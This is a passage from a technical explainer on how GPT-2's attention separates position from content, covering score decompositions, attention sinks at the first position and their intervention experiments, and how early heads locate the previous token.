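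The same measure was higher in BLOOM (about 0.15) and Llama 2 (between 0.19 and 0.32), two models that don't add position embeddings to their input.

### What the query-key matrix has to do

Perpendicular embeddings don't guarantee small mixed terms, because the query-key matrix comes between them. Take a token embedding $(1,0)$ and a position embedding $(0,1)$. Their dot product is 0. But with a matrix that swaps the two coordinates, the content-to-position term is

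$$(1,\,0)\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix} = 1$$

So the matrix must also keep position and content apart. Song and Zhong propose that in most heads it has the form

$$W_{QK} \approx V L V^\top + D + \text{noise}$$

The columns of $V$ are the main directions of the positional averages, $L$ is a small matrix that combines them, and $D$ is diagonal. To test this decomposition in layer 6, the researchers set aside each matrix's diagonal, rotated the rest to line up with the position directions, and changed small entries to zero. In many heads, most of the remaining entries belonged to the top 20 or so position directions.

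With this form, the mixed terms are zero in the ideal case where the content vectors are perpendicular to the position directions and all the entries of $D$ equal the same number $d$. The low-rank part $VLV^\top$ then gives zero, and $D$ contributes $d\,(e \cdot p)$, which is also zero.

If the diagonal entries differ, $D$ contributes $\sum_k d_k e_k p_k$, which can be large even when $e \cdot p$ is zero. If tokens and positions use different coordinates, as Simon's finding suggests, every product $e_k p_k$ is small, so the sum is also small when the diagonal entries are moderate in size. This connection appears in neither source. It combines a measurement on the input embeddings with one on a later layer, so it would need checking in layer 0.

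The proposed form describes position better than content. A positive diagonal explains why some heads match copies of a token, since $\sum_k d_k e_k^2$ is then always positive. It doesn't explain why L0H7 matches "iens" with a different token, " sap". Much of that matching must come from the formula's noise term. The noise can't be negligible in any case, because a query-key matrix has rank at most 64, while a diagonal matrix with no zeros on its diagonal has rank 768. With 20 position directions, the noise must have rank at least 684 to make up the difference, even if its individual entries are small.

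### The factorisation theorem

Song and Zhong also give a preliminary theory of why near-orthogonality helps a model. They prove that, under certain conditions, the exponential of a scaled score (the attention weight before softmax divides by the total) is approximately a product of four factors, one for each comparison term and each with its own matrix. A head could then adjust how it matches tokens without changing how it matches positions.

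The conditions are as follows:

- Each query and key input is the sum of a content vector and a position vector, each of length at most 1.
- The dot product of any content vector with any position vector is small. The largest such value is called the incoherence.
- The query-key matrix is the sum of four matrices, one per comparison term. Each consists of a small, fixed number of pieces $a\,u v^\top$, where $u$ and $v$ are vectors of the kinds that the term compares and $a$ is between −1 and 1.

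The relative error of the product is then at most proportional to the incoherence. In each piece of the content-to-content matrix, $u$ and $v$ are both content vectors. If the key's input is a position vector $p$, the piece contributes $a\,(e \cdot u)(v \cdot p)$. The factor $v \cdot p$ is at most the incoherence, so the content-to-content matrix has little effect on positions. The error bound also holds with high probability if the matrices contain a certain amount of random noise.

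The theorem shows that a model can control the four terms separately. It doesn't imply that the two mixed terms are small, since their matrices can be as large as the others. The removal test suggests that GPT-2 makes little use of the mixed terms.

The conditions also limit the size of a term, because with vectors this short it can't exceed the number of pieces in its matrix. L0H1's content-to-content scores for matching tokens reach about 12.5 after division by 8, so its matrix would need at least 13 pieces. The possible error grows with the number of pieces.

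### Gibson's approximate keys

LayerNorm still couples position and content through the key's scale. The approximation behind Gibson's positional kernels removes this coupling. For a query at position $i$, the key at position $j$ becomes

$$k_j \approx \underbrace{\frac{e_j + p_i}{\sigma(e_j + p_i)}\,W_K}_{\text{content part}} + \underbrace{\frac{p_j - p_i}{\tilde\sigma_j}\,W_K}_{\text{position part}}, \qquad \tilde\sigma_j = \sqrt{\frac{|p_j|^2 + C^2}{768}}$$

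Here $|p_j|$ is the length of the position embedding after subtracting the mean of its coordinates, and $C$ is halfway between the smallest and largest token embedding lengths, measured the same way. For a fixed query, the first part depends only on the key's token and the second only on its position.

Near-orthogonality justifies the formula for $\tilde\sigma_j$. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared length of a sum of two perpendicular vectors is the sum of their squared lengths, so the scale can be computed from the two lengths without the angle between them.

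The content part is accurate for keys near the query because a token's scale changes slowly from one position to the next. The position part is less accurate because its scale ignores which token is present and can be off by about 20%. If the position part contributes 0.5 to a key's score after division by 8, a 20% error changes the score by 0.1 and the key's weight before normalisation by about 10%. If it contributes 3, a 20% error changes the weight by a factor of about 1.8. Gibson subtracts $p_i$ to limit this effect by keeping the position part small near the query.

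The share of attention that this approximation typically shifts, about 5%, is a total variation distance:

$$\mathrm{TV} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{j \le i} \left|\alpha^{\text{approx}}_{ij} - \alpha_{ij}\right|$$

It measures how much attention would have to move between keys to turn one pattern into the other. Gibson reports it for the six context heads.

The approximation should be worse for distant keys, where the position part is larger, and for tokens with unusually long or short embeddings. Heads with nearly uniform kernels, such as L0H5 and L0H11, are therefore a harder test than the six context heads. A 5% shift matters more if it all falls on one important token. Gibson argues that a shift of this size does little harm to neurons that collect small amounts of evidence from many tokens.

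### Two models built on the expansion

Two encoder models from 2020 keep only some of the terms by design, and each keeps a different set. GPT-2's designers did not choose how large each term would be.

*Rethinking Positional Encoding in Language Pre-training* proposes TUPE, which drops both mixed terms. One argument is that a word has little to do with its absolute position, especially in BERT, whose training joins sentences from different documents into one input. Plots of the four terms in a trained BERT model also support dropping the mixed terms, since both look uniform and so barely affect the attention.

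An ablation tested the two changes separately. The scores are averages over GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks.

| Model | Matrices for words and positions | Mixed terms | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | same | kept | 82.96 |
| BERT with separate matrices | separate | kept | 83.64 |
| TUPE, basic version | separate | dropped | 83.81 |

Most of the gain came with the separate matrices. Dropping the mixed terms added only 0.17 points, and individual tasks moved by more than that in both directions. One fell from 71.3 to 69.5, while another rose from 87.5 to 89.0. The mixed terms therefore seem dispensable in BERT, but the experiment gives little reason to think they do harm. (Both versions with separate matrices also supply position information in every layer, while BERT supplies it only at the input, so the separate matrices may not deserve all the credit for the first gain.)

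He, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *DeBERTa*, made the opposite choice, keeping both mixed terms and dropping position-to-position. They argue that how strongly two words are related depends on the distance between them, so "deep" and "learning" are more closely related when adjacent than when in different sentences. In their ablation, removing content-to-position lowered accuracy on RACE, a reading-comprehension test, from 71.7% to 69.3%, and removing position-to-content lowered it to 69.6%. The losses on three other tests were between 0.3 and 1.7 points.

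These results are compatible because DeBERTa uses relative positions. Its position vectors represent the distance between two tokens, so terms with the same names do different jobs:

| Term | With absolute positions | With relative positions |
|---|---|---|
| content-to-position | "iens" favours position 2 | "iens" favours the previous token |
| position-to-content | a query at position 3 favours " sap" | a query favours " sap" if it is the previous token |
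| position-to-position | a query at position 3 favours position 2 | every query favours the previous token |

With absolute positions, only the position-to-position term contains the positions of both tokens, so only that term can compute the distance between them. With relative positions, the mixed terms already contain the distance, and the position-to-position term is a fixed function of distance for each head. He et al. dropped the position-to-position term because they expected it to add little information. The content-to-position term can probably replace it, since any component common to all content vectors would give every query the same preference for certain distances.

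### What one GPT-2 head can't do

None of GPT-2's six terms combines the key's token with its distance from the query. So, apart from the effect of the LayerNorm scales, a given query favours one token over another by the same factor at every distance. For example, a single layer 0 head can't make " chloride" favour " copper" over " sodium" nearby and do the reverse further back.

GPT-2 can partly get around this by using several heads with different kernels, such as L0H7 for nearby tokens and L0H10 for those further back.

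DeBERTa's position-to-content term combines the key's token with distance, as does the rotary method used in many newer models. *Deconstructing Positional Information* (2025) describes rotary encoding as multiplying the content interactions by a function of distance, whereas additive methods add a separate position term. Gibson gives the extreme example of a rotary head that could score one token above another at even positions and below it at odd ones, which a single positional kernel can't describe.

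Lequeu, Barboule and Piwowarski (2026) returned to full separation in *Give it Space! Explicit Disentangling of Positional and Semantic Representations in Encoders*. They trained a six-layer encoder that stores absolute position in 48 coordinates and content in another 720. Its attention scores have no terms that mix position and content, and it normalises each part separately, which removes the coupling through a common scale. The encoder scored 0.78 on GLUE and 0.86 on SQuAD, a question-answering test, while a similar model that adds learned position embeddings to its input scored 0.79 and 0.82. Part of the difference may come from the encoder's 48 extra coordinates.

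This model's feed-forward steps still processed the position and content parts together. The position part gradually came to represent the document's structure, and tokens from the same sentence formed increasingly distinct clusters in deeper layers. So the position part came to depend on the text, even with separate coordinates and no mixed terms.

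## Why does the first position attract so much attention?

Many of GPT-2's heads put much of their attention on the first position, whatever token is there. Researchers call this an attention sink, and the 57% that Vig and Belinkov measured in 2019 was an early sign of it. MIT HAN Lab, which named the phenomenon, attributes it to the softmax, which makes the weights for each query sum to 1. A head must therefore put its attention somewhere even when no token is relevant.

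This explains why some key should collect the leftover attention, but not how so many heads come to put it on the first one. Queries with different tokens at different positions all attend strongly to the same key. In the six-term split, the bias terms capture any preference for a key that is the same for every query.

### The first position in layer 0

Kamoda and colleagues trace the attention sink in layer 0 to LayerNorm. The first position embedding has a far higher variance than the others, so LayerNorm divides all the terms of the key at position 0 by an unusually large scale. Before this division, the first position's score is negative. The division keeps it negative but brings it closer to zero, which is a high score if the other keys' scores are strongly negative.

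For example, suppose that two keys each have a position term of −2 before LayerNorm. A scale of 0.1 turns this into −20, and a scale of 0.4 turns it into −5. After the usual division by 8, the key with the larger scale leads by about 1.9, so it gets 6.5 times as much weight. (These numbers are invented.)

Kamoda and colleagues compare this to an if-then condition that applies to the first position in every head. But its effect depends on the sign of the head's score before the division. If the score were positive, the large scale would lower it.

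This advantage fades as the text grows because, apart from the peak at position 0, bias-to-position gives recent tokens higher scores, which eventually overtake the first position's. With the earlier slope of 0.02 per position, and assuming position 0 starts 3 above the line after division by 8, this term alone would give the first position 64% of the attention from a query at position 10, 6% at position 100, and 0.002% at position 500. Kamoda and colleagues see the same effect in the real curves, where the peak is visible in the bias-to-position scores but softmax suppresses it for a query at position 500.

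The paper's explanation is an interpretation of the weights, and no experiment tests it by changing the first embedding's variance. It also covers only layer 0, while most of GPT-2's attention sinks are in deeper layers.

### The query bias in deeper layers

*A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* follows the sink through layers 4 to 11 (layers 3 to 10 when counted from zero) and averages over them. It leaves out the other layers because their sinks are weaker.

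In any layer, the query bias gives the key at position $j$ a shift of

$$\Delta_j = \frac{b_Q W_K^\top x_j^\top}{\sigma_j}$$

where $x_j$ is the residual stream at that position. (The paper's notation omits LayerNorm, and so the scale.) In layer 0, this shift is the sum of bias-to-position and bias-to-content. In later layers, $x_j$ also contains the output of every earlier layer, so the shift no longer splits into a token part and a position part.

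The researchers computed the shift for every head and position. The shifts at the first position were far larger than the rest and clearly separated from them. To find out whether these large shifts come from the position or the token, they needed a counterpart of the position embedding for deeper layers.

### The effective positional encoding

They define the effective positional encoding of position $j$ as the position embedding plus what layer 0's feed-forward step makes of it:

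$$\mathrm{EPE}_j = p_j + \mathrm{MLP}(p_j)$$

The feed-forward step is also called the MLP (multilayer perceptron). If this step were linear and layer 0 did nothing else, $\mathrm{EPE}_j$ would be exactly what the position embedding adds to the layer's output. The step is not linear, so the researchers ran it on each token embedding with and without the position embedding and subtracted one output from the other. The median cosine similarity between this difference and $\mathrm{EPE}_j$ was above 0.82 at every position and above 0.99 at the first.

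Including layer 0's attention and LayerNorm lowered the median at the first position to 0.76, which corresponds to an angle of about 40 degrees. This figure is more relevant to the real model. The effective encoding is therefore a good but inexact approximation of the position signal.

The first position's effective encoding has three very large coordinates (138, 378 and 447), each more than 15 standard deviations from the mean. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) call such values massive activations. They found them in many models, but in GPT-2 only at the starting token.

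LayerNorm makes these coordinates dominate the key. Suppose one coordinate of the residual stream is 3,000 and the other 767 are near 1. The standard deviation is then about 108, so LayerNorm reduces the large coordinate to about 28 and brings the others close to zero. This removes almost all the information about the token, so the normalised vectors of two tokens with massive activations are nearly the same, as Sun and colleagues point out.

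The vector $b_Q W_K^\top$ has one entry for each coordinate of the residual stream, and in almost all layers its largest entries are at the same three coordinates, so the product of the two vectors is large. The researchers also measured the cosine between each head's query bias and the key it computes from each position's effective encoding. The values cluster at high positive numbers for the first position and are mostly negative for the others, so the bias raises the first position's score and lowers the others.

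Each head has its own query bias and key matrix, but all heads in a layer read the same residual stream. One set of large coordinates can therefore mark the first position for all of them, as long as training adapts each head to it.

The blog post *the curious case of the bos token* tested coordinate 447 by raising it slightly at the first position, after LayerNorm, and measuring the change in attention on a short prompt. In layers 4 to 11, counted from zero, attention to the first position rose for 99.9% of heads and query positions.

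The post attributes most of the coordinate's growth to the feed-forward step in layer 2, not layer 0. The two accounts are compatible if layer 0 marks the first position and layer 2 amplifies the mark. However, *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* finds that later feed-forward steps process the position signal similarly but with a weaker effect, so the accounts still differ on which layer contributes most.

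### Ten interventions

To test this mechanism, the researchers ran GPT-2 on 300 texts under ten conditions, including the unaltered model. The texts were 100 each of ordinary sentences, mathematics problems and program code, all cut to 40 tokens. The researchers measured the average attention weight from queries in the second half of each text to the first position, across all heads in layers 3 to 10. They excluded queries in the first half because these have few other keys to attend to, which would inflate the average.

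| Change to the model | Attention to first position | Share of baseline |
|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 0.563 | 100% |
| Replace the first position embedding with the second | 0.017 | 3.0% |
| Swap the first two effective encodings | 0.035 | 6.2% |
| Remove all position embeddings | 0.099 | 17.5% |
| Set the query bias to zero in every layer | 0.251 | 44.7% |
| Skip every feed-forward step | 0.283 | 50.3% |
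| Zero the key matrix at the three large coordinates | 0.367 | 65.2% |
| Swap the first two raw position embeddings | 0.557 | 99.0% |
| Zero the first token's embedding | 0.561 | 99.7% |
| Zero the key matrix at three random coordinates | 0.563 | 100.0% |

If every query spread its attention evenly, the first position would receive 0.034 on this measure, or 6% of baseline. Swapping the effective encodings therefore reduces attention to the first position to about the level of an average position, and replacing its position embedding reduces it below that level.

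The replacement also shows that the causal mask is not enough to cause the sink. The sink disappears even though position 0 is still the only position that every query can attend to, and still attends only to itself. Removing all position embeddings leaves position 0 with about three times the even share of attention, so the mask may contribute a little, but this result is hard to interpret because GPT-2 never saw such inputs in training.

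Zeroing the first token's embedding rules out the token's identity as the cause of the high attention. This result has a technical weakness, because moving a constant vector between the token and position embedding tables changes what "zero" means without changing the model. Removing all position embeddings has the same weakness, and so does the effective encoding itself. Replacing the first position embedding with the second, which gives the strongest result in the table, avoids it because moving a constant changes both position embeddings equally.

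The researchers made both swaps in the output of layer 0's feed-forward step. In one swap, they removed the part of the first position's output that lies along the direction of its effective encoding, and added an equally long part along the direction of the second position's encoding. They made the opposite change at the second position. In the other swap, they used the directions of the raw position embeddings. If they had instead given each of the first two tokens the other's raw embedding at the input, the result of this swap would contradict the result of the replacement.

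These two results show that the feed-forward output marks the first position in the direction of the effective encoding, not the raw embedding. The raw embeddings may still matter, because the residual stream also carries them past the feed-forward step, and the swap did not change that copy. The swap would also be a weak control if the output points only slightly in the raw embedding's direction, because it would then have changed very little.

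Skipping the feed-forward steps halves the sink, as the mechanism predicts. But this removes all twelve steps, so it can't show which one matters. Zeroing the key matrix at the three large coordinates is a more specific test, and the control shows that zeroing three random coordinates doesn't have the same effect.

### Why part of the sink survives

Removing the query bias lowers attention to the first position only to 0.251, whereas it would be expected to fall to around 0.034 if the bias were the whole explanation. The paper attributes the remaining excess to secondary contributors it doesn't identify, though there are plausible candidates.

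LayerNorm's bias $\beta$ becomes part of the query bias after folding, so if the researchers zeroed only the stored $b_Q$, the contribution from $\beta$ remained.

Another reason is that all queries share a direction. *the curious case of the bos token* reports that the residual vectors at different positions often have cosines above 0.5, and that almost all queries from layer 4 onwards have a positive dot product with the key weights for coordinate 447. Like the average embedding in layer 0, this shared direction acts as an extra query bias, although it belongs to the comparison terms.

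The post also reports an apparent exception in L7H0, where most queries have a negative dot product with the first key. The negative sign comes from the key bias, which has no effect on attention.

Zeroing the three large coordinates leaves even more of the sink, 65%, although it removes their contribution to every term and not only to the bias terms. A possible reason is the effect Kamoda and colleagues found in layer 0. LayerNorm has already made the first position's other coordinates tiny, so without the three large ones its score, leaving aside the part that is the same for every key, is close to zero. If most other keys have negative scores, the first position still gets more attention than they do. Setting the query bias to zero would reduce the sink more because it also removes the penalty on the other keys. The published interventions don't test this explanation.

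### Longer texts

Forty tokens is a small part of the 1,024 that GPT-2 can process, and in a longer text more keys share the attention with the sink. Suppose a head gives the first of 30 keys 56% of its attention. With 500 keys, that share falls to about 7% if the first key keeps the same lead over the average of the others. The researchers report qualitatively equivalent results at other lengths but give no figures.

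Other measurements suggest that many sinks are strong enough to persist in longer texts. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, used passages of up to 512 tokens and counted a head as having a sink if it gave the first token at least 30% of its attention. By this definition, 55.3% of heads in the original GPT-2 model they tested had a sink.

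They then replaced LayerNorm's changing divisor with a fixed number and fine-tuned the model to work with it. In GPT-2 Medium, the first position's vector reached a length of about 3,600 in the original but stayed between roughly 300 and 500 in the altered version. The share of heads with a sink fell only to 45.3%. Sinks therefore don't require an unusually long vector or LayerNorm's variable scale, although fine-tuning may have replaced one mechanism with another.

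### Models without these parts

In *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2025) provide independent evidence that position embeddings matter in GPT-2. They gave several models a single token repeated 64 times. In models without absolute position embeddings, every position then has the same internal vector, so nothing distinguishes the first key from the rest. The share of heads with a sink fell from over 90% on ordinary text to zero in the Llama and Mistral models, but only from 77% to 62% in GPT-2 XL, where the first position's embedding still distinguishes it from the others.

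However, the tokens in ordinary text differ from one another, and models can form sinks on such text without position embeddings. Gu and colleagues trained small models with six ways of handling position, including none, and sinks appeared in all of them. Sinks also appear in many models that have no query bias, and even in transformers without feed-forward steps. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* concludes that different architectures produce sinks through different circuits.

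Two studies describe other ways a sink could form. Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Position Zero Special?*, found a circuit spanning two transformer blocks that creates a sink from the structure of causal attention alone. That structure is not enough in GPT-2, where replacing one position embedding almost eliminates the sink. Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026), in *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?*, studied models with rotary encoding. The first position attends only to itself, so its vector depends only on its own token, and later heads can use that vector as a reference point. The sink in these models reflects the identity of the first token, whereas zeroing that token's embedding hardly affects GPT-2's sink.

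The circuits may differ because they all solve the same problem of where to put unneeded attention. Gu and colleagues tested this by replacing softmax with a function whose weights don't have to sum to 1. In billion-parameter models, the share of heads with a sink fell from 45% to 2.5%, while validation loss rose only from 3.07 to 3.10.

Sun and colleagues kept softmax but gave each head an extra learned key and value that belong to no token. Unlike the key bias $b_K$, this extra key competes with the other keys in the softmax. They trained one GPT-2 model with this addition and a standard one without it. Both performed equally well, but the model with the extra keys had no massive activations and placed most of its attention on those keys, even in the early layers.

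## How is position told from content after the first layer?

In layer 0, a head reads the sum of two vectors that we can look up in tables. Layer 1 reads that sum plus everything layer 0 has added to it. Layer 0's attention heads have mixed in vectors from earlier tokens, and its feed-forward neurons have responded to the token and the position together, so we can no longer look up the part that comes from position. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* could test its effective positional encoding against the whole of layer 0 only at the first position, which attends to nothing but itself. At later positions, attention brings in earlier tokens, which confounds the comparison.

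We therefore need to define position before we can split a score in a later layer. The same algebra as before then gives the four terms, but the terms depend on the definition we choose.

### Averages over texts and repeated tokens

Song and Zhong define position by averaging. They run GPT-2 on 6,400 texts and record the residual stream at every position in a given layer. Write $x_{c,i}$ for the vector at position $i$ of text $c$, and $m$ for the mean of all these vectors. Then

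$$x_{c,i} = m + \mathrm{pos}_i + \mathrm{con}_{c,i}, \qquad \mathrm{pos}_i = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{c} x_{c,i} - m$$

where $C$ is the number of texts. The positional part is the same in every text, and content is whatever remains. The texts are 512 tokens long, and the measurements leave out the first token because of its attention sink. *Exploring Context Window of Large Language Models via Decomposed Positional Vectors* applies the same averaging directly to queries, keys and values.

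In layer 0, this definition nearly reproduces the centred position embeddings. The tokens at position 200 differ from text to text, so their average embedding is about the same as at any other position. If the texts are independent, averaging over 6,400 of them leaves a sampling error about 1/80 the size of a typical content vector.

Another approach is to remove variation in content from the input. We give GPT-2 a single token repeated 1,024 times, record the residual stream at each position, and subtract the mean over positions. All the tokens are the same, so any differences that remain between positions must come from the position embeddings and the causal mask. The choice of token has very little effect.

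Both methods give smooth curves that need only a few dimensions, between 9 and 15 by Song and Zhong's estimate, depending on the layer. With a repeated token, the curve at layer 2 is again a helix. Its three main directions are within about 10 degrees of the original helix's, but the curve follows a different path through them. A layer 2 head tuned to the original position embeddings would therefore often get the position wrong.

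Position remains prominent through most of the model. Song and Zhong subtracted the mean, then calculated the ratio of the positional averages to the full vectors, measuring each along the direction in which it varies most. On OpenWebText, the ratio stays above 0.97 up to the input of layer 8, then falls to 0.48 at the input of layer 11 and 0.08 at the model's output, where position is probably no longer needed. On program code, it has already fallen to 0.81 at the input of layer 4. The measure uses only the strongest direction, while content is spread over many, so a ratio of 0.97 does not mean that position makes up 97% of a vector.

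The two definitions could disagree about anything that is related to position without being the same as position:

| Information in the residual stream | Average over texts | Repeated token |
|---|---|---|
| The position itself | position | position |
| The number of the current sentence | position as far as it follows the average trend, otherwise content | absent |
| How often the token has occurred before | position as far as it follows the average trend, otherwise content | position, because the count equals the position |
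| The identity of the previous token | content | absent, because it never changes |

Averages over texts describe how the model behaves on normal input, but they also include any property of the text that tends to change with position. Input that repeats one token avoids this problem but is unusual. On such input, a duplicate-token head, for example, finds a match at every earlier position. The similar shapes of the two curves are weak evidence that the definitions agree, since smooth curves can look alike and still differ in the details a head uses.

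### The four terms in induction

Song and Zhong used their averages to split the scores of heads involved in induction, the ability to continue a pattern from earlier in the text. Suppose a story begins "Mara Quist opened the letter" and " Mara" appears again a page later. GPT-2 can predict " Quist" even if the name never appeared in its training data. An induction head at the second " Mara" attends to " Quist", the token that followed the first " Mara", and raises the probability of predicting it again.

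Song and Zhong found three attention patterns among these heads, and in each one a single term dominates:

- Attention to neighbouring tokens comes mainly from position-to-position.
- Attention to earlier copies of the current token, such as the first " Mara", comes from content-to-content.
- Attention to the token after an earlier copy, such as " Quist", also comes from content-to-content.

Song and Zhong conclude that induction heads match token information and do not memorise relative positions. This makes sense, because the earlier copy of a token can be any distance away. They plot a few heads from GPT-2 and BLOOM that they consider representative, so the plots don't show how many heads behave this way. They also use "induction heads" loosely, since attention to neighbours is typical of the previous-token heads that supply information to induction heads, not of induction heads themselves.

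For each query position in all 144 heads, Song and Zhong found the key with the highest position-to-position score among those the causal mask allows. In more than 43% of heads (at least 62), this key was at the query's own position for over 80% of positions. These heads are mostly in the early layers. Because the positional vectors change smoothly, the keys just before the query also score highly. Song and Zhong offer this as an explanation for why so many heads attend locally.

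However, the test includes only keys up to the query, so a head can pass if its scores simply rise from left to right, without peaking at the query. Song and Zhong added the mean $m$ back to the positional vectors for this test because it helped heads pass. The mean works like a query bias, which in layer 0 gives later positions higher scores, so it may do something similar here. The result therefore shows a preference for recent keys, but not necessarily a peak at the query.

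### Positional kernels in later layers

We can also estimate positional kernels beyond layer 0 by averaging a head's keys at each position over about 500 texts, taking the dot products of these averages with a query, dividing by 8, and applying softmax. This assumes that the average content of a key is the same at every position. The assumption is clearly false for the attention sink, so we have to leave out the first few positions. It also fails for information such as the number of the current sentence. Gibson derives the kernels only for the first layer, and in later layers they are better treated as a rough guide.

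The effective number of tokens, $1/\sum_j \kappa_{ij}^2$, measures a kernel's spread and equals $n$ if the kernel is uniform over $n$ keys. By this measure, layer 1 has many broad kernels, while layers 2 to 4 have many local ones. Three induction heads in layer 5 (L5H0, L5H1 and L5H5) have nearly uniform kernels, which agrees with Song and Zhong's finding that induction heads choose keys by content.

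### How early heads find the previous token

Local kernels in layers 2 to 4 include those of the previous-token heads, which are the hardest case for the split. Loosely defined, a previous-token head is one that attends more on average to the previous token than to the token at any other distance, and 69 of GPT-2's 144 heads meet this definition. Most do so only weakly, but L3H3 gives the previous token about twice as much attention as all other tokens combined, and L4H11 gives it about a hundred times as much.

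L2H2, L3H3 and L4H11 still attend to the previous token when neighbouring positions share the same embedding, which suggests that they don't find it just by comparing position embeddings. To test this, we can divide the 1,024 position embeddings into groups of ten neighbours and replace each embedding with its group's average, so that positions 20 to 29, for example, all have the same embedding. GPT-2's output hardly changes. Groups of 5 or 20 also do little harm, and performance starts to break down only with groups of around 50 or 100. L0H4 and L0H7, which have local kernels and read the embeddings directly, do depend on the exact embeddings.

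L2H2's scores before the causal mask suggest how the early previous-token heads work. Near the query, later keys score higher than earlier ones, except for the query's own position, which scores low. The mask then removes the later positions, leaving the previous token with the highest score.

In this invented example, a query at position 3 scores five keys, and all terms are already divided by 8:

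| | Key 0 | Key 1 | Key 2 | Key 3 (own) | Key 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising position term | 0 | 1.1 | 2.2 | 3.3 | 4.4 |
| Penalty for matching the query | 0 | 0 | 0 | −4 | 0 |
| Score | 0 | 1.1 | 2.2 | −0.7 | masked |
| Attention weight | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.67 | 0.04 | 0 |

Without the penalty, the query's own position would get 68% of the attention. Without the mask, key 4 would get most of it.

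Neighbouring keys are easier to tell apart when their scores fall on the steep part of a wave than when they fall near its crest. A wave is nearly flat at its crest, so if the crest is at the previous token, the keys next to it get almost the same score. With a period of 300 positions, one step away from the crest lowers the score by 0.0002 times the wave's amplitude. On the steepest part, one step changes it by 0.021 times the amplitude, about 95 times as much. The query in L2H2 accordingly lines up with the direction in which the helix is moving at the previous token, rather than with the previous token's point on the helix.

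The penalty appears to depend on content. When the same token occurs twice in a row, these heads attend less reliably to the previous token, because it also matches the query. In the example, giving key 2 the same token as the query would lower its score to −1.8, and 64% of the attention would go to key 1. A penalty based on position would affect only the query's own position. So early previous-token heads combine a rising position term with a content-to-content term that is negative for matching tokens, the opposite sign from a duplicate-token head's.

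It is less clear whether the slope is steep enough. If the score falls by $a$ with every step back, and the query's own position gets almost no attention, the previous token receives a share of $1 - e^{-a}$. A share of two thirds, as in L3H3, requires $a = 1.1$, or 8.8 before division by 8. L0H1's position-to-position scores vary by only about 40 over all keys, and a slope this steep would cover that range within five positions. The previous-token heads may have much larger position terms than L0H1, or something besides a smooth slope may help them attend to the previous token.

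### Recovering exact positions

L2H2 needs exact position information. If we average the position vectors from the repeated-token method in groups of ten just before layer 2, L2H2 no longer finds the previous token reliably. Averaging the original embeddings in the same way does not have this effect, so layers 0 and 1 must be able to restore the missing detail.

The broad kernels in layer 0 may explain this. Suppose position $j$ contributes the number $j$ to the residual stream, and averaging in groups of ten turns this into a staircase with steps of height 10. A head that attends evenly to the last 50 tokens outputs the average of the staircase over those positions. When the query moves forward by one, the window gains a key and loses the one 50 places further back. The new key's value is five steps higher, so the sum rises by 50 and the average by 1. The head's output is therefore a ramp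 again, with a different value at each position.

With groups of 100, the same head would give the same output for about 50 positions in a row. This fits the group size at which performance breaks down. However, no experiment has tested the explanation, and real kernels fade gradually instead of ending after 50 tokens.

The causal mask is essential here because it moves the window forward with the query. It can also supply some position information on its own. Zuo, Guerzhoy and Guerzhoy (2025), in *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings*, found that nearby vectors are more similar than distant ones even in models without position embeddings, including some with random weights. A simple case shows why this can happen. If a head attends evenly to all tokens so far, its output at position 100 is an average over almost the same tokens as at position 101.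 For independent tokens, the correlation between an average over the first $n$ and one over the first $k$, with $k$ larger, is

$$\sqrt{n/k}$$

This gives 0.995 for 100 and 101 tokens, but 0.5 for 100 and 400.

Neither definition would count this similarity as position. The averages contain different tokens in each text, so they cancel out over many texts, and when a text is one token repeated, they are all the same. A later head could still use the similarity to find nearby tokens, and Song and Zhong's method would attribute the resulting attention to the content-to-content term.

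However, the causal mask is a poor substitute for position embeddings. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) trained small models on data with strong positional biases. Models with position encodings learned biases towards both the beginning and the end of a sequence, while models with only a causal mask learned just the bias towards the beginning. The paper concludes that the mask favours early positions and does not act as a full positional encoding. In GPT-2, the mask more likely refines the position embeddings than replaces them.

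### What L4H11 does differently

Before the mask is applied, L4H11's scores are high at the position just before the query, whereas L2H2's are low at the query's own position. A slope could not easily explain L4H11's hundredfold preference for the previous position, because the score would have to fall by 4.6 with every step back.

L4H11 depends on information that earlier layers have moved between tokens. Stopping every fifth position from attending to the previous one in layers 0 to 3 breaks L4H11's attention at those positions, even with the position embeddings intact. The likely sources are six earlier heads with the low score at their own position: L1H0, L2H2, L2H4, L3H2, L3H3 and L3H7. Each one weakly identifies the previous token, and L4H11 seems to combine their outputs into a precise result. But the intervention affects every head in four layers, so it doesn't show which heads matter.

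An experiment on a single prompt shows how this information can be used later. The prompt had GPT-2 repeat a phrase and stopped after " ninja". Earlier in the prompt, " turtle" had come after " ninja", and GPT-2 predicted " turtle" with 99% probability. In the altered run, L4H11 attended to " ninja" from " pirate" instead of from " turtle", and its output was twice as large. An induction head would then attend to " pirate" as the token that came after " ninja". In this run, GPT-2 predicted " pirate" with 65% probability and " turtle" with 26%.

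Changing L4H11's attention without doubling its output had little effect, probably because the earlier heads still supplied the correct information. L4H11 is therefore one of several sources, and doubling its output may exaggerate its normal role.

It is harder to say whether L4H11 finds the previous token by position or by content. An earlier head that attends to the previous token could copy that token's position vector, its identity, or both. L4H11 could then use the copied position to match the key at that position, or the copied identity to match a key with that token. Matching by identity would make it also attend to other copies of the token. At " cat" in "the cat", for example, every earlier " the" would match.

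The evidence appears to conflict. Song and Zhong say attention to neighbouring tokens comes from the position-to-position term, and L4H11 is among the heads they plot. But averaging the repeated-token position vectors in groups of ten just before layer 4 barely degrades L4H11, which suggests that the head doesn't depend on exact positions.

The two definitions may explain the conflict. On ordinary text, a head that copies the previous token's position writes nearly the same vector at position 200 in every text, so Song and Zhong's averages include that vector. On a repeated token, the early previous-token heads can't work properly, because every key matches the query. Position vectors taken from a repeated token may therefore lack the signal that L4H11 uses, and if so, averaging them would leave that signal intact. Averaging Song and Zhong's positional vectors in groups of ten would be a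 better test.

### Do early heads write position into the residual stream?

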